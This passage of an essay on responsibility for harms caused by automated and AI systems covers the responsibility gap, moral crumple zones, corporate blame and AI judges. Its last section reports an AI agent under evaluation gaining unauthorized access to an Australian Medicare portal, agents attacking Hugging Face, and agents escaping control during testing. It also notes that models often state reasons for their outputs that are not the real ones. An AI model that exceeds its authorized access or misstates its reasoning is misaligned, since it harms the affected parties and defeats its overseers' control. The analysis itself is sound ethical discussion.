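*Many hands* is the problem that so many people contribute to a system that no one person seems to have caused the harm. One company collects the scans, another trains the program, a manager picks the threshold and a radiologist reads the result. Fewer people were involved in Pintarich's letter, and still nobody had decided what it said about interest. Nissenbaum's second barrier is the attitude that *bugs* are a fact of nature. Since all large programs have some, people may treat every bug as bad luck, including those that careful testing would have caught. People also use the *computer as a scapegoat*, as when a clerk blames the computer for a mistake and ends the conversation there. The last barrier is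 *ownership without liability*, in which companies claim full property rights in their software but use their licenses to disclaim responsibility for what it does.

One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s, some of whom died. The software had errors, and the maker had removed hardware safeguards that earlier models had and was slow to believe the hospitals' reports. Many people contributed to the overdoses, but several of them had plainly done something wrong. Better records and stricter liability would help in such cases.

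Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap* which such measures can't close. We normally hold a manufacturer responsible for a machine's defects and an operator responsible for how she uses it. But if a machine changes its own rules as it works, neither of them can predict what it will do. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, sets out the general argument, which in steps goes like this:

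1. Current AI systems lack the capacities that moral responsibility requires, so they cannot be responsible for harm.
2. A person is responsible for a harm only if she could control it and foresee it.
3. When a system acts on its own, it interferes with people's control or foresight.
4. So for some harms nobody is responsible, although it seems that somebody ought to be.

The third step is doubtful as it stands, because people can foresee a harm without knowing who will suffer it. In the invented screening example, the software missed six of the 60 women with cancer. Nobody could have named those six beforehand, but anyone who had seen the test results knew that it would miss some. Similarly, a driver who speeds past a school isn't excused because he doesn't know which child he might hit. People are normally responsible for a harm if they foresaw what kind it would be and roughly how likely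 it was.

The clinic may therefore be to blame for taking too large a risk, or for never measuring it. If the risk was reasonable, perhaps nobody is to blame for a particular missed cancer, just as when two careful radiologists miss one. The clinic still has to explain the miss and treat the woman. Matthias's gap remains only for kinds of harm that nobody had reason to expect, and the more often developers see their systems behave in surprising ways, the less plausibly they can say they had no reason to expect harm.

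In practice, when an automated system fails, the blame usually falls on whoever was closest. Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 paper. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and its makers. One of her cases was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. When the speed sensors iced up, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying the aircraft by hand at that altitude, had to take over. They reacted badly, and much of the public discussion was about their errors. The subpostmasters whom courts convicted on Horizon's figures had even less control over that system than the pilots had over theirs.

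A harder case is the Uber test car that struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 while its safety driver was looking away from the road. Federal investigators found that the driver had been distracted by her phone, but they also criticized Uber's weak oversight of its drivers and its inadequate safety culture. Prosecutors charged the driver and not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, since watching the road was her job, but a company that pays someone to watch a car that almost always drives itself should expect her attention to wander. In such cases the operator may deserve blame, but it can be a mistake not to consider who else does.

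### Partners, tools and companies

Several philosophers have tried to close the gap by finding a familiar relationship that explains why a person is responsible for what a machine does.

Sven Nyholm, whose argument Köhler recounts, calls the agency of current AI *supervised*. The system pursues a goal according to certain rules while someone with authority over it can stop it or take over. Nyholm concludes that the person and the machine act together, with the person in charge. If an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative, we hold the adult responsible for what they did together, and he thinks we should treat the owner of a self-driving car in a similar way.

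Köhler accepts that AI has supervised agency but denies that this is enough for a person and a machine to act together, which requires capacities he expects current AI to lack. He thinks the person is simply using the machine as an instrument. The machine may still be an agent. On the functionalist view, the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero is one because it represents the board, aims to win and picks its moves accordingly. Animals are also agents on this view, and people often use them as instruments. A man who sets his dog on a neighbor is still responsible for the attack, even though the dog decided where to bite.

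If Köhler is right, whether machines judge matters much less for responsibility than either side tends to assume. Someone who uses an AI is responsible for using it whether or not it judges. The user can't escape responsibility by saying that the AI made the decision, nor can the maker by saying that it only supplied information.

But the account holds only if the supervision is real, and it leaves open who the user is. A radiologist who chooses to consult the software is using it. If the clinic orders her to recall every woman the software flags, it is more accurate to say the clinic is using both her and the software.

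Can a clinic itself be responsible, or only the people in it? In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman whose job was to close the doors was asleep, and the captain could not see from the bridge whether they were shut. Captains had asked for indicator lights, but managers had dismissed the request. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. But the prosecution of the company for manslaughter failed in 1990, because English law then required at least one sufficiently senior person to be guilty of manslaughter too. Parliament changed the law in 2007, and courts can now consider how senior management organized the work.

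The philosopher Philip Pettit used the ferry disaster to argue that a company can be responsible even when no member is to blame in proportion to the harm. He based this partly on the claim that a group can reach conclusions none of its members hold. Suppose three managers decide whether to let software clear scans without a radiologist. They agree that the software must be accurate enough, that staff must be able to monitor it, and that the clinic must be able to afford it.

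| | Accurate enough? | Can staff monitor it? | Affordable? | Should the clinic use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manager B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Manager C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the clinic votes on each requirement separately and follows the results, it will use the software and be able to state its reasons, even though all three managers think it shouldn't. If a woman's cancer then goes undetected, each manager can truthfully say he was against using the software.

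That doesn't clear them completely, because any of them could have noticed the odd result and objected to the procedure. But it shows why adding up individual guilt can leave something out. It also shows that an entity without a brain of its own may hold something to be true for reasons, which weakens the argument that machines can't judge just because they lack brains.

Whatever one thinks of a company's guilt, it is well equipped to answer for an outcome. It keeps records that can explain what happened, has money for compensation, and can change how it works. But a fine may fall on shareholders or, in a public hospital, on patients. Blaming the company can also spare a manager who knew better. A company and the people in it can both be responsible, so investigators should examine both.

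### Could a machine be accountable?

Even if a language model or an agent does judge in the full sense, it doesn't follow that it can answer for its own mistakes. Children judge too. A six-year-old who decides that the ice is thick enough to stand on has a reason and may be able to state it, but if his sister falls through, we hold the adults in charge responsible.

Explaining the outcome is the part of accountability that a machine comes closest to meeting. To meet it, the machine would have to keep a record of what it did and give the actual reasons for its output. Experiments with planted hints show that the reasons machines give are often not the actual ones.

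A machine might be able to put the outcome right by writing to the woman, ordering another scan and correcting her file, if a clinic had given it the authority. It could also have money to pay for damage. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for making good any damage they caused. But somebody would have to pay into a fund for the robot or buy its insurance. A company could put a small sum into the fund, let the robot take the liability, and protect the rest of its own money.

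It is even harder for an AI system to bear the consequences of its errors. Developers can delete or retrain a model, and retraining may well stop the error from recurring, but so does replacing a car's brakes, which nobody considers punishment. A sanction works on a person because she can foresee it, wants to avoid it, and will still be the same person when it arrives. It is unclear what would count as the same individual when a model runs in thousands of copies at once. Brian Cantwell Smith's requirement that a judge must *care* fits accountability better than it fits judgment, because people can modify a system to which nothing matters but can't hold it accountable.

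An accountable machine may someday be possible, but it would need lasting interests of its own and something to lose. There may be good reasons not to build one.

### The weight of a verdict

In the January 2026 film *Mercy*, an AI judge gives a police officer 90 minutes to lower his "guilt score" from 97.5 to 92 percent, or it will execute him. Sonali Chakravarti, who studies juries at Wesleyan University, uses the film to argue that a machine could not reach such a verdict even with a perfect score, because some verdicts must come from people who bear responsibility for them.

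She argues that a machine measures how much uncertainty there is, whereas jurors have to ask what kind of doubt they have, and whether it calls for more discussion or means the evidence falls short. Jurors imagine being in the defendant's place, and they know they may be inflicting pain on an innocent person. She thinks this unease is part of judging guilt, not a flaw in it. She draws on the legal historian James Whitman, who traces "reasonable doubt" to medieval Christians who feared that only God should judge others.

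This has a weakness as an argument about accountability. Whitman says the unanimity rule lets twelve people share the moral responsibility and so "diffuse it among themselves", which deliberately creates Nissenbaum's problem of many hands. Jurors usually give no reasons for their verdict, don't compensate anyone they wrongly convict, and face no penalty for an honest mistake. The jury that convicted Seema Misra may have felt fully responsible for its decision, but she still went to prison for a theft that never happened.

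Chakravarti's case is stronger as an argument about what a community owes to someone it punishes. It seems wrong for people to imprison someone when none of them has had to face the question of whether he deserves it. That reason would hold even if the machine were more accurate. But it applies mainly to punishment, and is a weak reason to let only humans decide parking fines.

The barrister Zoe McCallum argues the opposite in *I would rather be judged by a robot* (Inforrm, 2026), an edited debate speech jokingly attributed to Claude "as told to" her, with a warning that the views may not be the speaker's own. She says an AI judge would have read every precedent, would decide like cases alike and would never be tired. The Crown Court, by contrast, had a backlog of 80,000 cases at the end of last year, and some defendants and complainants were waiting three to five years for a trial.

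The speech relies on a well-known study of Israeli parole boards, which found that they granted parole far more often just after a meal. Other researchers dispute this finding, according to the speech's own footnote. McCallum's claim that a machine "publishes its error rate" is also weaker than it sounds. Researchers can check mammography software against biopsies, but they have no comparable test for guilt. Testing a machine against past verdicts would measure how often it agrees with juries, including when they were wrong.

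Her best argument is about delay. Waiting four years for a trial harms a defendant, and hardly anyone answers for that harm. It would be odd to refuse him a quick and accurate decision for the sake of accountability.

In *I would rather be judged by a robot*, a short commentary on the speech, Downes (2026) grants most of the speech's points but asks why being judged by a machine still doesn't feel right. He suggests that people sense countless variations in a case that they can't name. They may well do so, but a convicted man can't challenge a consideration that nobody can name, so the ability that might make a human verdict wiser also makes it harder to check. The unease about machine judges could also be a prejudice. Woods (2022), in *Robophobia*, argues that bias against nonhuman deciders hurts people, for example if they reject self-driving cars over a single fatal accident.

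Vos would let courts use machines to decide cases only with people's free and fully informed consent. He expects some litigants to prefer a machine's decision in minutes to a judge's in months or years, beginning with matters such as the amount of damages for an injury. He notes that eBay already resolves most of its 60 million disputes a year without a person. Consent provides much of what Chakravarti finds missing, since the machine's verdict is not inflicted on someone who chose it. But the choice may not be very free if the alternative is a four-year wait.

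### When nobody is there to read the output

A judge who receives 1,000 AI recommendations still has to approve them. An AI agent can reach a conclusion and act on it without a person in between. When that happens, nobody can follow the augmentation view's advice to treat the output as information.

On 18 June 2026, US time (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI says the agent was an unreleased model under evaluation, and that the company's review found no sign it had accessed patients' records or personal information.

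Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and messages that a minister later tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. Four weeks later, on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public later that month, and OpenAI apologized.

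On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Sam Altman, the company's head, had declined to appear. "We should have handled our responsibilities better," Kwon said (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*). Asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers about the breach, he replied that staff had thought of it as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He called this "not good enough" (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). He said that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests and would notify those affected at once, even before it fully understood an incident. A week before the hearing, it had reported another hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

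Kwon was answering for a company, not for something he had done himself. He explained the delay and described repairs, but HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty. The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

The usual conditions for blame don't fit the moment of access very well, since no one at OpenAI seems to have known what the agent was doing. They fit much better with the decisions people made beforehand, about what the agent could reach and how closely to watch it, and afterward, about when and how to tell Australia. Even if no one can be said to have judged that the agent should enter the portal, it should be possible to identify who let it run for weeks without anyone noticing.

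On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, but it did not release the review's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the recommendations include considering mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI incidents and options for a "failure to prevent" offense. Britain already has an offense of this type for bribery. A company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors need not show that any director knew. A similar offense for AI would remove the excuse of ignorance. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, seems to have had this in mind when he said that nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded".

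California sued OpenAI six days later. The lawsuit, which followed the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face, accuses the company of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance, and seeks damages. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these claims yet, and OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. The complaint is about how the company built, tested and described its systems, so a court could decide the case without deciding whether any of the agents made judgments.
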